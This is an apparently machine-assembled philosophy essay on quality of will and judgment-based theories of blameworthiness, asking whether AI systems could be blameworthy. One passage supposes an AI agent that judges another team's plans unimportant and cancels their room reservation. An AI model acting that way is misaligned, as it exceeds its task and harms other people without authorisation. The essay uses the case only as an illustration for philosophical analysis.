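# Blameworthiness grounded in normative judgments, and whether AI systems could make such judgments

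## Blame, quality of will and AI systems

A person is blameworthy when she is a fitting target of blame for something she did, failed to do or felt. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) illustrates what can make blame fitting with an example of two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because someone pushed her, and Babila because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but once you learn why each of them did it, you will probably think of Babila as cruel and disapprove of her conduct, while you won't react this way to Abegail.

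Babila and Abegail differ in quality of will, which is the regard, disregard or ill will towards others that an agent's conduct expresses. Babila's step expresses ill will towards you, whereas Abegail's expresses no attitude towards you because the push fully explains it. Many philosophers hold that this difference is why Babila is blameworthy and Abegail is not.

People also say that a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour, or a cat for knocking over a vase. Such remarks only name a cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) separates them from the blame that people direct at one another and give up when they forgive. A machine, such as a faulty brake, can be to blame in the causal sense. The dispute is over whether an AI system, a computer program that learns to do things its makers did not spell out, could ever be blameworthy in the way that Babila is.

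### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Modern work on quality of will goes back to a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Its subject was determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. Philosophers had long argued over whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism were true. Strawson approached the dispute through ordinary feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contempt that I won't feel at the accident.

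Resentment of this sort is, like gratitude, one of the reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show. We feel indignation when someone shows ill will towards somebody else, and guilt when we have shown it ourselves. Strawson thought that all these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another some degree of goodwill or regard, though we demand more from a friend than from a stranger. He thought the attitudes were too deeply rooted in human relationships for a general theory about causes to make us give them up. If he is right, a program isn't beyond blame just because its design and inputs fix its behaviour.

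Resentment can give way for two different reasons, which the philosopher Gary Watson later called excuses and exemptions. Excuses, such as "He didn't mean to" or "He didn't know", concern the act. If we accept one, we accept that the injury was compatible with all the goodwill we demand, but we still demand goodwill from the person and may well resent the next thing he does. When we exempt someone because "He's only a child", we accept that the demand itself is out of place for this agent, at least for now. Towards an exempt agent we tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. That attitude leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment. On this view, we can talk to such a person and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

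A machine that harms someone seems easy to exempt from blame. Its makers repair or retrain it, and they do not expect goodwill from it. Anyone who thinks an AI system could be blameworthy has to explain why this exemption would stop applying, and for which kind of blame.

### Three senses of responsibility

The kind of blame matters because "responsible" has several senses. Watson separated two of them in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), a reply to Susan Wolf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts the exchange, Wolf had argued that we assess a person only superficially if we trace her bad conduct to her values without asking how she came by them, for example through a traumatic childhood. Watson answered that such an assessment isn't superficial, because conduct that flows from someone's values reveals where she stands on what matters. He called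 this kind of responsibility attributability. An agent is responsible in this sense when her conduct shows something about her for which we can morally appraise her.

But Watson agreed with Wolf that holding people responsible involves more than this. We also make demands of them and respond adversely when they fall short. To be accountable is to be subject to those demands and to responses such as resentment. Because these responses can hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. We may be right to call someone cruel even if her upbringing made it so hard for her to learn respect for others that full resentment would be unfair.

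David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability, which is openness, in principle, to a demand to justify what one did or felt. The demand can make sense even when nobody is in a position to press it. According to Angela Smith's (2012) reply, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation, not a justification, because height does not reflect anyone's view of what there is reason to do. Contempt does reflect such a view, so we can ask a contemptuous person to defend it. Smith also argues, against Shoemaker, that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

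If the three senses of responsibility are distinct, an agent can be responsible in one sense and not in another. Shoemaker (2014), in *Qualities of Will*, uses this possibility to explain why people feel so torn about psychopathy, clinical depression and dementia. It may also apply to machines. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, and by blame they mean a negative moral evaluation together with disapproval, without anger. The claim that an AI system deserves resentment would be much bolder and would need a separate argument, unless attributability is enough for accountability, as some philosophers think.

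### What quality of will consists in

Taylor Madigan (2023), in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility*, counts at least five things that philosophers have meant by "will", including the capacity to choose, the effort a person makes, and what she wants. The choice between these meanings matters for AI systems because a machine might have one of these states and lack the others. Altehenger and colleagues sort the leading accounts into three groups.

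On a desire-based account, quality of will consists in what an agent wants, or fails to want, for its own sake. Such desires are called intrinsic. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed the best-known version in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that a person is blameworthy when an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the absence of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, explains her conduct in a way that makes sense of it from her point of view. Babila is blameworthy on this account because she wants you to be in pain for its own sake. If she wanted only to get past you and didn't care about your pain, her lack of an intrinsic desire for your welfare would count against her instead.

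On a second family of views, quality of will depends on what the agent cares about. In his later work, Shoemaker identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, such as distress when the thing cared for comes to harm. Chandra Sripada treats it as a complex motivational state closely tied to the agent's judgments about what is worth doing, among other things. On either account, Babila's step shows that she does not care about you as she should.

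T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Matthew Talbert hold the judgment-based account of blameworthiness, which locates quality of will in normative judgments. Someone makes a normative judgment when she takes a consideration to count for or against an action or attitude, or to have no weight. Babila, for example, takes the fact that stepping on your foot will hurt you as a reason to do it, when it is a reason not to. In a passage Shoemaker quotes from *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon says that an agent's attitude towards others consists in her reasons for acting, together with the fact that other considerations did not count for her as reasons against it. Her attitude therefore includes what she overlooked or dismissed as well as what she aimed at.

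All three families imply that Babila is blameworthy and Abegail is not, so the original example cannot be used to choose between them. They may differ on whether an agent is blameworthy if it has goals but no view of what counts as a reason, or if it weighs reasons without feeling anything.

Not everyone accepts that praise and blame depend only on quality of will. Madigan imagines a field-goal kicker whose terrible kick is heading wide until a hawk catches the ball and drops it between the posts. A skilled kicker who tried just as hard and scored without help would deserve praise that this one does not. So praise and blame sometimes also depend on how well people carry out what they will. This seems right about sport, and perhaps about engineering, where someone may blame herself for a miscalculation that showed no lack of concern for anybody. It does less to challenge the verdict on Babila,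 because you blame her for meaning to hurt you, however clumsy or deft she was.

The term "attributionism", which Neil Levy introduced in 2005, covers more than the judgment-based account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Scanlon, Smith and Talbert, but also to Arpaly, whose account rests on desire, and warns that the label fits some of them better than others. The term also misleadingly suggests a theory of attributability alone, whereas attributionists claim that once conduct is attributable to an agent in the right way, nothing further is needed to hold her accountable. Watson had described two kinds of responsibility, and Luvisotto (2023) observes in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* that philosophers came over time to treat them as rival theories, especially after Levy's intervention.

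### The judgment-based account in four steps

Set out as an argument about a particular agent, the judgment-based account runs as follows.

1. The agent makes a normative judgment.
2. Her conduct or attitude expresses that judgment.
3. The content of the judgment is objectionable.
4. Blame is therefore fitting.

Each of the first three steps is needed. Abegail may hold ugly views about you, but her stepping on your foot does not express them, because the push caused it and her judgment did not. If a stranger stamps on your foot to make you jump back from an oncoming car, his act does express a judgment, but nobody could reasonably object to the judgment that saving your life matters more than sparing your foot. A commuter who treads on your foot because you stand between him and the door has no wish to hurt you, but he gives your pain no weight, and on this account that is enough. He need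 not have put the thought into words. Smith holds that we can ask people to justify attitudes whose grounds they never consciously considered.

Many critics object to the move from an objectionable judgment to fitting blame. They would add a further condition, most often moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. They say it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring your pain if that person cannot grasp why it matters. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert reject this further condition. If they are wrong, an AI system would have to satisfy more than the four steps to be blameworthy.

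The steps do not explicitly require a body, feelings or a childhood. Making a normative judgment may still require some of these, but that would have to be argued. The question is now most pressing for language models, and the answer depends partly on how they come to behave as they do.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict text from a large collection of books, web pages and computer code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continate almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant, because it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it again, partly on examples of good answers and partly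 by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely in similar situations. Altehenger and colleagues give the example of a computer game character whose task is to maximise a human player's enjoyment. Positive feedback from the player strengthens whatever tendency led to it. For a language model, the score may come from people who compare answers, from another model that grades them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers choose the examples and the scores, and may write down principles for the model to follow, but they do not set the weights by hand.

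On its own, a trained model only produces text. To run it as an agent, a developer connects it to a program that gives it a task and lets some of its output operate tools, such as a web browser, calendar or email account. The program carries out the action specified in the model's text and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The weights usually stay fixed throughout, so the agent's record of the task is in the accumulating text or in files it can consult. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. For example, a model asked to find a meeting room might write that another team has reserved the only otherwise free room, that the other team's plans are not important, and that it will cancel their reservation, and then cancel it.

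If a person did this, the four steps would be easy to fill in. Altehenger and colleagues base their own case on desires and decline to say whether AI systems can make normative judgments. But they point out that if AI systems can, the accounts of Scanlon, Smith and Talbert would also suggest that these systems can be blameworthy. Being able to make such judgments would establish only the start of the chain, however. The sentence about the other team's plans might be only a likely continuation of the preceding text, or it might record a judgment that played no part in the cancellation. Could a language model running as an agent both make an objectionable normative judgment and express it in what it does?

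## Scanlon and Smith: responsibility for what rests on our judgments

People seldom decide to resent someone. A man hears that a colleague has taken credit for his work, and he resents her. If he then learns that she spent the meeting defending him, and he is thinking clearly, the resentment fades. He chose neither change, but both followed from what he took to be reasons. Scanlon and Smith think he is responsible for the resentment because it is connected in this way to his view of reasons.

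### Judgment-sensitive attitudes

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon calls attitudes of this sort judgment-sensitive. An ideally rational person would have such an attitude if and only if she judged that there was sufficient reason for it. Belief, intention, fear and contempt all fit the definition. Hunger does not, because it doesn't go away when someone judges that there is no good reason for it. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, criticises Scanlon's account but explains what it holds us responsible for. On that account, you can ask me to justify my political views or my sense of what is trivial, but not my skin colour or my compulsions.

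Most of us fall short of the ideally rational person in the definition. The man might go on resenting his colleague after learning that she defended him. His resentment would still be judgment-sensitive, because it is the kind of attitude that responds to reasons in an ideally rational person, and so his friends can tell him that he ought to stop resenting her. Scanlon describes such attitudes as in principle "under the control of reason". Scanlon does not mean that the man has controlled his resentment, or even that he could.

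Choice still matters on this account. Scanlon's 1986 Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, began from the observation that our appraisal of someone can depend crucially on whether she chose what happened. Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, explains how this can be true even if choice is not a condition of responsibility. When we ask whether someone chose a bodily movement, we are finding out whether it expresses her judgments. Abegail did not choose to step on your foot, so you can't infer from the step how she regards you. But despising someone is already a judgment that he is unworthy of regard, so he would take no comfort in learning that you never chose to despise him.

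Scanlon thinks that before we fine or imprison someone, we should ask whether he could have avoided the penalty, because it may be unfair to burden a person who had no chance to avoid it. Watson took such questions to mark a second kind of responsibility, accountability, but Scanlon thinks they concern only the fairness of the penalty. On Scanlon's view, a man who commits crimes because he places no value on other people's lives is responsible for those crimes, and is a bad person, whatever we decide about punishing him.

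### Meaning and impaired relations

Ten years later, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon separated an action's meaning from its permissibility. In *Blame: Taking it Seriously*, Mason (2011) summarises an action's meaning as the significance someone has reason to assign to it, given the agent's reasons for doing it. Suppose two nephews visit their aunt in hospital every week, one because he is fond of her and the other because he wants to be in her will. Both act permissibly, but if the aunt found out why the second nephew came, she would have reason to see his visits differently.

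On the later account, an action makes someone blameworthy if it shows something about her attitudes towards others that impairs the relations they can have with her. To blame her is to judge her blameworthy and to see your own relationship with her as changed accordingly. Scanlon's example is a friend called Joe, who tells cruel jokes about him at a party. Joe has fallen below the standards for how friends should act and feel towards each other. Scanlon can respond by trusting Joe less or by ending the friendship.

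Because strangers have no friendship to impair, Scanlon holds that all rational beings stand in a moral relationship with its own standards. If someone violates these standards badly enough, we may refuse to make agreements with him, decline to help with his projects, or stop taking pleasure when things go well for him. But even a person with no regard for others keeps his claim not to be hurt or killed, to be helped when in dire need, and to have promises to him kept.

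Mason objects that this leaves out the feeling in blame. Scanlon grants that he might resent Joe, but thinks he could blame Joe without resentment: "I might just feel sad". Mason answers that sadness is the wrong kind of response because it is about what happened, not directed at the person who did it. She imagines Joe's indulgent mother telling him to stop because his jokes make his friend sad. The mother shields Joe from blame by turning everyone's attention to the sadness. Mason also finds Scanlon's list of responses too thin for serious wrongs. If a man has abused your daughter for years and escaped conviction with the help of an expensive lawyer, refusing to make agreements with him seems a feeble form of blame.

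These objections to the account of blaming seem fair to me, but they mostly don't affect the account of blameworthiness. Joe is blameworthy because of the attitude his jokes reveal, however his friend ends up feeling about it. Machines raise a further difficulty, because a person may have no such relationship with a machine to begin with, and it is then unclear what she could withdraw from it.

### Whether Scanlon's view is still judgment-based

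In a footnote to her 2012 paper, Smith says it is no longer clear whether Scanlon thinks responsibility presupposes judgment-sensitivity. He now emphasises the significance of attitudes for relationships, and he has backed away from the idea that moral appraisal carries even an implicit demand for justification. Smith accepts neither change, so she doubts whether people should still call her view "Scanlonian".

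The remark matters because states that don't rest on any judgment can still impair people's relations. An illness might leave a father unable to take any interest in his children, though he thinks as highly of them as ever. His condition would impair their relations with him. If that were enough to make him blameworthy, blameworthiness would not depend on normative judgments, and the later view would not be judgment-based.

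Scanlon's later view still depends on judgments when it is applied to actions, though. An action's meaning depends on the agent's reasons, and so on what she took to count for or against acting. If an AI system cancels another team's room reservation, either of Scanlon's accounts would have us look for the system's reasons, because the cancellation is an action. It is less clear whether the later view depends on judgments for attitudes that someone has without acting on them, and for those Smith's view is the clearer example of a judgment-based account.

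### The rational relations view

Smith calls her position the rational relations view. Her dissertation, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, already contained the main idea that a mental state is ours, in the sense that matters for moral assessment, if it has the right normative connection to our underlying judgments. In the 2012 version, Smith holds that an agent is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, meaning her assessments of what reasons she has and what is important.

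Suppose that Babila sneers at you. On this view, she is morally responsible for the sneer if it reflects some assessment of hers, for instance that you are not worth taking seriously, because it then makes sense in principle to ask her to justify it. This doesn't imply fault, since people are equally responsible for kind or dull things they do. She is blameworthy only if the sneer also violates a moral norm that we can expect reasonable people to accept. It makes no difference if she has since forgotten her reasons.

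On this view, people are responsible for most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, because these tend to change as their view of the reasons changes, even though they can't change them at will. They are also responsible for many omissions, and for what they notice, overlook or happen to think of. Smith's main example in her 2005 paper "Responsibility for Attitudes" was her own failure to remember a friend's birthday, which she had not chosen to forget. What we remember often depends on what we think important, which is why a friend may be hurt by a forgotten birthday and want to know how it happened.

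On this view, people are not responsible for their intelligence or heartbeat, just as they are not responsible for their height. Smith recalls failing a hearing test at school, which mortified her but gave nobody grounds for reproach. She also excludes some states that look like attitudes. If a hypnotist makes a man think "Jones is evil" about his best friend every time the phone rings, the thought will baffle him as much as anyone. Asking him to defend it would be pointless, because it does not reflect his own assessment of Jones.

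Smith writes that attitudes "reflect" judgments, "embody" them or are "based on" them, and these could be three different relations. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends her and proposes a single reading, on which we should hold someone to account for an attitude as we would if she had explicitly made a judgment with the same content. This reading clarifies the practice but does not specify what has to be going on inside an agent for this treatment to be correct. We would need to know that for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

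### Why blame contains a demand

Smith argues that when we morally criticize someone, we always demand, at least implicitly, that she justify what she did or felt, and acknowledge fault if she can't. If someone calls me selfish, she is claiming that I have given too little weight to other people's interests, and I can dispute this, offer an excuse or admit it. I have nothing to defend if she calls me ugly. On Smith's view, this is why we can blame people only for things that reflect their judgments. We may call a dog vicious and keep away from it, but we can't blame it for attacking us, because the attack expresses no view about our worth that the dog could defend or give up.

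The vocabulary also shows this connection. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, notes that "responsibility" contains "respond", "accountability" contains "account" and "answerability" contains "answer". Other animals respond to one another, and may retaliate, but they cannot explain what they object to.

Smith denies that a demand to change an attitude presupposes the power to change it at will. We can re-examine the grounds of an attitude, and if we find them mistaken, the attitude will usually change, though not because we decided to change it. Such demands are also common. People ask "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?" or "What in the world do you find funny about that?", and neither question is about something anyone chose.

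### The man who fears spiders

Shoemaker objects that Scanlon and his allies conflate attributability with answerability and ignore the importance of accountability. To separate the first two, he needs an example of something that reflects morally on a person but that it would not make sense to ask her to justify. He takes one candidate from Smith's own work.

A man is afraid of spiders but sincerely denies that they are dangerous. On Smith's view, his fear and his denial reflect opposite judgments about whether spiders are dangerous, so he is answerable for both. Smith means this as a case of ordinary irrationality, since she does not think people are responsible for genuine phobias.

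Shoemaker has two objections. The first, which Hubbs quotes, is that the link between the man's judgments and his fear seems to have been severed, since we would expect someone who judges spiders harmless not to fear them. In the second, Shoemaker grants that the man is answerable for each attitude but questions whether he is answerable for the combination. Nobody judges that it would be good to hold conflicting attitudes, so the man's irrationality reflects no judgment of his, and it would be senseless to demand that he justify it. Yet we do hold people responsible for being irrational, so it seems that they can be responsible for something without being answerable for it.

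In reply to the second objection, Smith argues that the irrationality consists of nothing more than the two attitudes. She compares it to racism. Few racists think of themselves as racist, let alone value being so, but we can hold them responsible without finding such a judgment. Once we know that a woman is responsible for her contempt towards people of another race and for refusing to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. Likewise, the man is responsible for being irrational because he is responsible for the fear and the belief.

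Smith admits that the comparison is imperfect. Racial contempt is objectionable by itself, whereas there may be nothing wrong with either the man's fear of spiders or his belief that they aren't dangerous on its own. She suggests that one of the two must be mistaken, and that we are criticising him for that one even if we don't know which it is. This works for spiders, which are either dangerous or not. It works less well for someone who intends to spend Friday night in Paris and also in London. Either plan might be sensible, and the fault seems to lie only in having both. Smith could still say that we are asking this traveller to reconsider her reasons for the two plans.

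The first objection is more fundamental, because Smith's treatment of the case depends on the fear involving a judgment. She thinks that people can take something as a reason without being aware of it, and that their sincere statements do not settle whether they do. If she is right about people, a language model's statements about what it considers important would not settle the matter either.

### The mother of a serial killer

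Shoemaker's other examples are emotional commitments that seem to persist without support from reasons. A mother may go on caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him to be a "worthless human being". A woman may still care about a former husband who treated her horribly. Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to demand that either woman justify her care, because she has no reasons to offer. But these commitments reveal a lot about who each woman is, and he concludes that they are attributable to her in a way that makes her responsible for them.

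Smith doubts that the mother's care is independent of reasons. A woman who gave up her son for adoption at birth and never saw him again would probably not feel it, and perhaps a mother whose son had never shown her any kindness wouldn't either. The care depends on a history, which people usually point to when they have to defend such attachments. What her son has done may outweigh the mother's reasons, but an attitude can still rest on a judgment when that judgment is poor.

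Her care depends on history, which is good evidence that something about the past explains it. It is harder to establish whether she takes the past to justify her care, and Shoemaker suspects that the past merely explains it. Smith calls her own reply unsatisfying and sees no way to settle the disagreement with examples.

Smith also does not think that psychology has settled the question. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in 2001 that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that people construct their reasoning afterwards. This seems to support Shoemaker, since the mother's talk of shared history might be a rationalisation. But Smith points out that Haidt denies only that conscious, effortful reasoning produces most moral judgments. The intuitions could contain evaluations, and in 2012 she knew of no experiment that convincingly showed whether they do.

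Hubbs offers a defence that would work even if the mother has no justification to give. He borrows it from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who noticed that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when there is no answer. Someone in a sneezing fit can reject the question, because people don't sneeze for reasons. A man who has pumped poisoned water into a house can reject "Why did you poison them?" if he didn't know the water was poisoned. But a petty thief who says "I just felt like it" accepts that he should have had a reason for stealing and that he didn't have a good one, so he does not reject the question.

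Hubbs holds that to be answerable for an act or feeling is to be responsible for either defending it or disavowing it. The thief can't undo the theft, but he can disavow it by admitting that it was unjustified. The mother may be unable to stop caring for her son, but she can disavow her care by saying that she ought not to care. In saying so, she treats her care as something that reasons bear on. Shoemaker might reply that the thief could have acted differently if he had thought about it, while the mother would still care however much she thought about it. Hubbs answers that this reply assumes responsibility requires control, which Scanlon and Smith deny.

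### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

Smith argues that even if Shoemaker is right that the mother's care rests on no judgment, it would be a mistake to call her responsible for it. Shoemaker's test for attributability is whether something helps to explain a person's motives and attitudes where norms apply to them. Obsessive-compulsive disorder meets this test. Someone who is constantly afraid of contamination may be unable to leave the house or keep up normal relationships, and other people take this into account when they deal with her. Tourette syndrome and severe depression also shape what people do and feel, but most of us do not hold anyone responsible for having these conditions.

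Smith imagines a speaker who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital after an accident, then takes it back on hearing that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. If "coward" only described what explains Joe's behaviour, the speaker would not need to take it back. Smith infers that we use such words only for people we consider answerable, and concludes that Shoemaker has not found a separate kind of responsibility.

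But the example is also a problem for Smith's own view. The woman who is afraid of contamination seems to judge that the door handle is dangerous and that she has reason to wash again. If her fear reflects these judgments, however mistaken, the rational relations view appears to make her answerable for it. Smith raises this worry in a footnote and calls it serious. She writes there that her general approach would be to show that phobias and similar disorders lack the required rational relation to the person's judgments, but she does not work this out.

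It is hard to see how she could. The fact that the woman's fear would persist whatever she concluded about the door handle doesn't distinguish it from the mother's care, which would also persist whatever the mother concluded, and it may not distinguish it from the ordinary man's fear of spiders. If people are not answerable for attitudes that no longer respond to their conclusions, Smith has to give up some of the cases she defends against Shoemaker. If they are answerable for them, so is the woman with the disorder. Hubbs's defence makes the problem worse, because he applies it to phobias as well as to stubborn affections. The woman can surely say "I know there is no reason to wash again", and by his standard that would count as disavowing her fear.

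A solution would probably have to involve causes. Perhaps the mother's care still responds to many considerations, such as a letter from her son or a memory of him as a boy, while the fear of contamination responds to almost none. Responsiveness would then come in degrees, and responsibility might too. Smith doesn't say this, and it would complicate her condition, but it would give us something to look for in an agent whose sincerity we can't assess.

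### One kind of responsibility or two

Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, Martha hints every year at what she would like for their anniversary, and every year George gives her carnations, her least favorite flowers, until she stops hoping. In the second, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. In Shoemaker's view, Martha holds George accountable only in the second story. In the first she holds him merely answerable, because she is disappointed in him but feels no resentment and wants no sanction.

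Smith thinks George is responsible in the same way for both failings, though one is much more serious. The carnations show that he attaches little importance to what his wife likes, and the affairs show that he disregards the most basic demands of a marriage. To support this, Smith changes the carnations story so that Martha loses patience and asks George, with obvious resentment, why he bothers. George and what he did are the same in both versions, so it would be odd if Martha's outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bears.

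Smith thinks it can be wrong to express blame or to punish even when someone is fully responsible. The critic may share the fault, or the matter may be none of the critic's business. So in *On Being Responsible and Holding Responsible*, Smith objects to theories that define being responsible in terms of when it would be fair to blame. If she is right that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, an AI system that was answerable for its conduct could not be exempt from resentment because resentment requires another kind. Anyone who wanted to spare it resentment would have to argue that its failing was slight, or that people had other reasons to hold back.

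### Levy: the bad and the blameworthy

Levy objects that none of this amounts to responsibility. He defends volitionism, the view that people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen. A doctor who harms a patient through lack of skill may be responsible indirectly, because she took the job knowing what it required. Levy agrees that attitudes can be vile and can reveal what a person is like. But we can call something bad without calling it blameworthy, and he thinks Scanlon and Smith need an argument for ignoring this difference for attitudes.

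Wolf had earlier made a similar charge of superficiality. She thought that if we only trace conduct to a person's "real self", we assess him much as we might assess an earthquake or a defective tyre. J. J. C. Smart would have accepted the comparison, since in 1961 he proposed that praising people for their moral qualities is a way of grading them, like praising their looks or strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many later philosophers resisted the idea of blame as grading, though some still regard blame as some kind of evaluative judgment.

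Smith answers that we demand nothing of people when we grade them. We expect someone accused of cruelty to defend himself, but not someone who fails a hearing test. She accepts that a dog, a toddler or a delusional man can be bad without being blameworthy, because their behaviour does not reflect judgments they could defend. But she argues that saying the same of a normal adult is disrespectful, because it treats him as someone to be managed rather than reasoned with.

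In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith extends answerability to many non-moral responses, including aesthetic ones, so on her view an answerable failing need not be a moral one. A philosopher is answerable for a careless argument, but the carelessness insults nobody, so it doesn't normally call for resentment. Moral failings differ because they concern what we owe to one another.

Levy tries to explain the demand for justification in his own terms. When I ask you to defend a racist attitude, I draw your attention to it and, if I also tell you why it is wrong, I help bring it under your control. You may be responsible for keeping it from then on, but it does not follow that you were responsible for it before I spoke. Hubbs's example of the thief suggests that the demand can also apply to past acts, since the thief has to admit that a finished act was unjustified. But the thief chose to steal, and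 Levy could say that this is why the demand is fair.

The forgotten birthday is a better test, because Smith didn't choose to forget it. She and her friend both felt that Smith owed an apology, and an apology seems to acknowledge responsibility. Levy replies that we also apologise to deny responsibility. If I lose my balance on a crowded train and step on your foot, I say sorry to let you know that I meant nothing by it. He thinks Smith's apology was of this sort unless she could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have helped her remember. He even takes her excuses, such as how busy she had been, to suggest that the lapse did not reflect her attitude to her friend.

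He may be right about that particular lapse. If pressure of work fully explains why she forgot, the rational relations view should excuse her too. But the excuse works by assuring the friend that she still matters, which seems to be what the friend wanted to know. Proving that the indifference was involuntary would hardly help someone who could easily have made a note of the date and forgot it only because she didn't care.

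### Control

Levy's arguments about control especially target the claim that our attitudes are in principle under the control of reason. If the steering wheel falls off my car, he argues, it doesn't help that cars are in principle steerable. He then imagines that humans are one of the few intelligent species in the galaxy whose height does not depend on their judgments. Martian followers of Scanlon would have to conclude that we are responsible for our height, because height in general is the kind of thing that is sensitive to judgment. This is absurd, and Levy thinks it is equally absurd to hold a person responsible for an attitude he cannot control just because rational people's attitudes respond to reasons.

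Levy's argument counts against deciding whether someone is responsible for an attitude by what kind of thing it is. It has less force against Smith, who asks whether a particular attitude reflects the person's judgment. My height reflects no judgment of mine, whatever is true of height on other planets, while a psychopath's indifference to pain seems to reflect how little weight he gives it. On this reading, the amount of control doesn't matter, and Levy has to show directly that an uncontrolled judgment cannot make anyone blameworthy.

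Levy comes closest with cases in which something other than the person has changed his character. Phineas Gage was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, after which he became dissolute and antisocial. Scanlon holds that attitudes produced by temporary illness or brain damage are not attributable to the person, but become so if the change is permanent and he does not reject them. Levy thinks it is wrong to blame Gage for the effects of his injury. He adds a case in which a neuroscientist alters a man's character for the worse, keeps his brain tissue in a fridge, and may or may not reverse the operation later. On Scanlon's test, whether the man is blameworthy today depends on what she does afterwards, and perhaps on whether the fridge keeps working.

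Smith's reply concerns Robert Alton Harris, a real murderer whom Watson had discussed. Harris suffered horrific abuse as a child and went on to murder two young men. He reportedly suggested afterwards that it would be amusing to dress up as police officers and tell their parents. Smith separates Harris's responsibility for becoming such a person from his responsibility for the judgments he expressed. Hardly anyone is substantially responsible for how they became who they are, but Harris was still able to judge what would be amusing, and he gave other people's lives no weight. Smith argues that denying his responsibility for this means denying that he was responsible for what he thought. She allows that a brutal upbringing can make criticism less severe, because it makes the importance of other people harder to appreciate.

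This answers the objection about upbringing better than the one about the neuroscientist. Smith can excuse the hypnotised man because the man is puzzled by his thought about Jones. A man whose whole outlook has been replaced would not be puzzled, and would defend his new judgments as his own. If only his present judgments count, he is blameworthy for them however he acquired them. Many people will find that hard to accept. It also matters for an AI system whose judgments, if it has any, come from a developer's training.

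### Knowledge

Volitionists think control requires knowledge, since nobody controls an effect she doesn't know she is having. Levy accuses Scanlon and Smith of neglecting this. If plants could suffer and we had no way of knowing it, we would harm them whenever we picked a rose, but it would be ridiculous to blame us for cruelty.

Smith agrees with the verdict and denies that her view implies otherwise. In her sense, a cruel person knows that he is causing suffering and does not regard that as a reason to stop. The rose-picker makes no such judgment. Her action may reflect a judgment that plants feel nothing, and she is answerable for that judgment, but reasonable people have no grounds to think otherwise, so she has violated no norm that we could expect her to accept. Smith therefore holds that what someone could have known affects whether they are blameworthy, but not whether they are responsible.

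That covers ignorance of the facts, but not a person who knows he is hurting you and cannot see why it matters. Scanlon holds that such a person still judges that your pain doesn't count against what he is doing. Levy thinks this misdescribes him, because people cannot ignore or flout a requirement they cannot grasp.

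## Talbert: blame without moral understanding

The person Levy has in mind is a psychopath in the philosophical sense. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, describes him as a generally rational agent who is "constitutionally incapable of seeing other people's pain as a reason" not to hurt them. He can hold down a job, plan a robbery and predict that a blow will hurt, but he never sees another person's pain as a reason in itself to hold back.

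The psychopath in this argument is an idealisation. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, explains that clinicians score a person out of 40 based on an interview and his past behaviour. Most people score 5 or 6, and the cutoff for psychopathy lies between 25 and 30, depending on the country. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, reports an experiment in which words like "murder" set off an automatic negative response in under a second among prisoners who scored low for psychopathy. Among those who scored high, the response was much weaker or missing, though they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a guest on a University of Chicago podcast, disputes the foundations of the diagnosis. The philosophical argument doesn't depend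 on who is right, because both sides of it stipulate the psychopath's incapacity.

Philosophers find the psychopath useful because he can reason about what to do but lacks the moral competence that usually comes with that ability. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two camps. One holds that the general ability to reason and govern oneself is enough for responsibility. The other holds that responsibility also requires the capacity to grasp and respond to moral reasons. Talbert belongs to the first camp.

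### The argument

Talbert first made his case in 2008 and has restated it several times. Put together from these versions, it runs as follows.

1. The psychopath makes judgments about what he has reason to do, and he governs his conduct by them.
2. If he knowingly hurts you in pursuit of some aim, his act expresses at least the implicit judgment that your pain does not count against what he is doing.
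3. This judgment is disrespectful, because you have a standing that makes your pain count.
4. Resentment is a fitting response to conduct that expresses such disrespect.
5. It is therefore fitting to resent the psychopath, even though he cannot see that he has done wrong.

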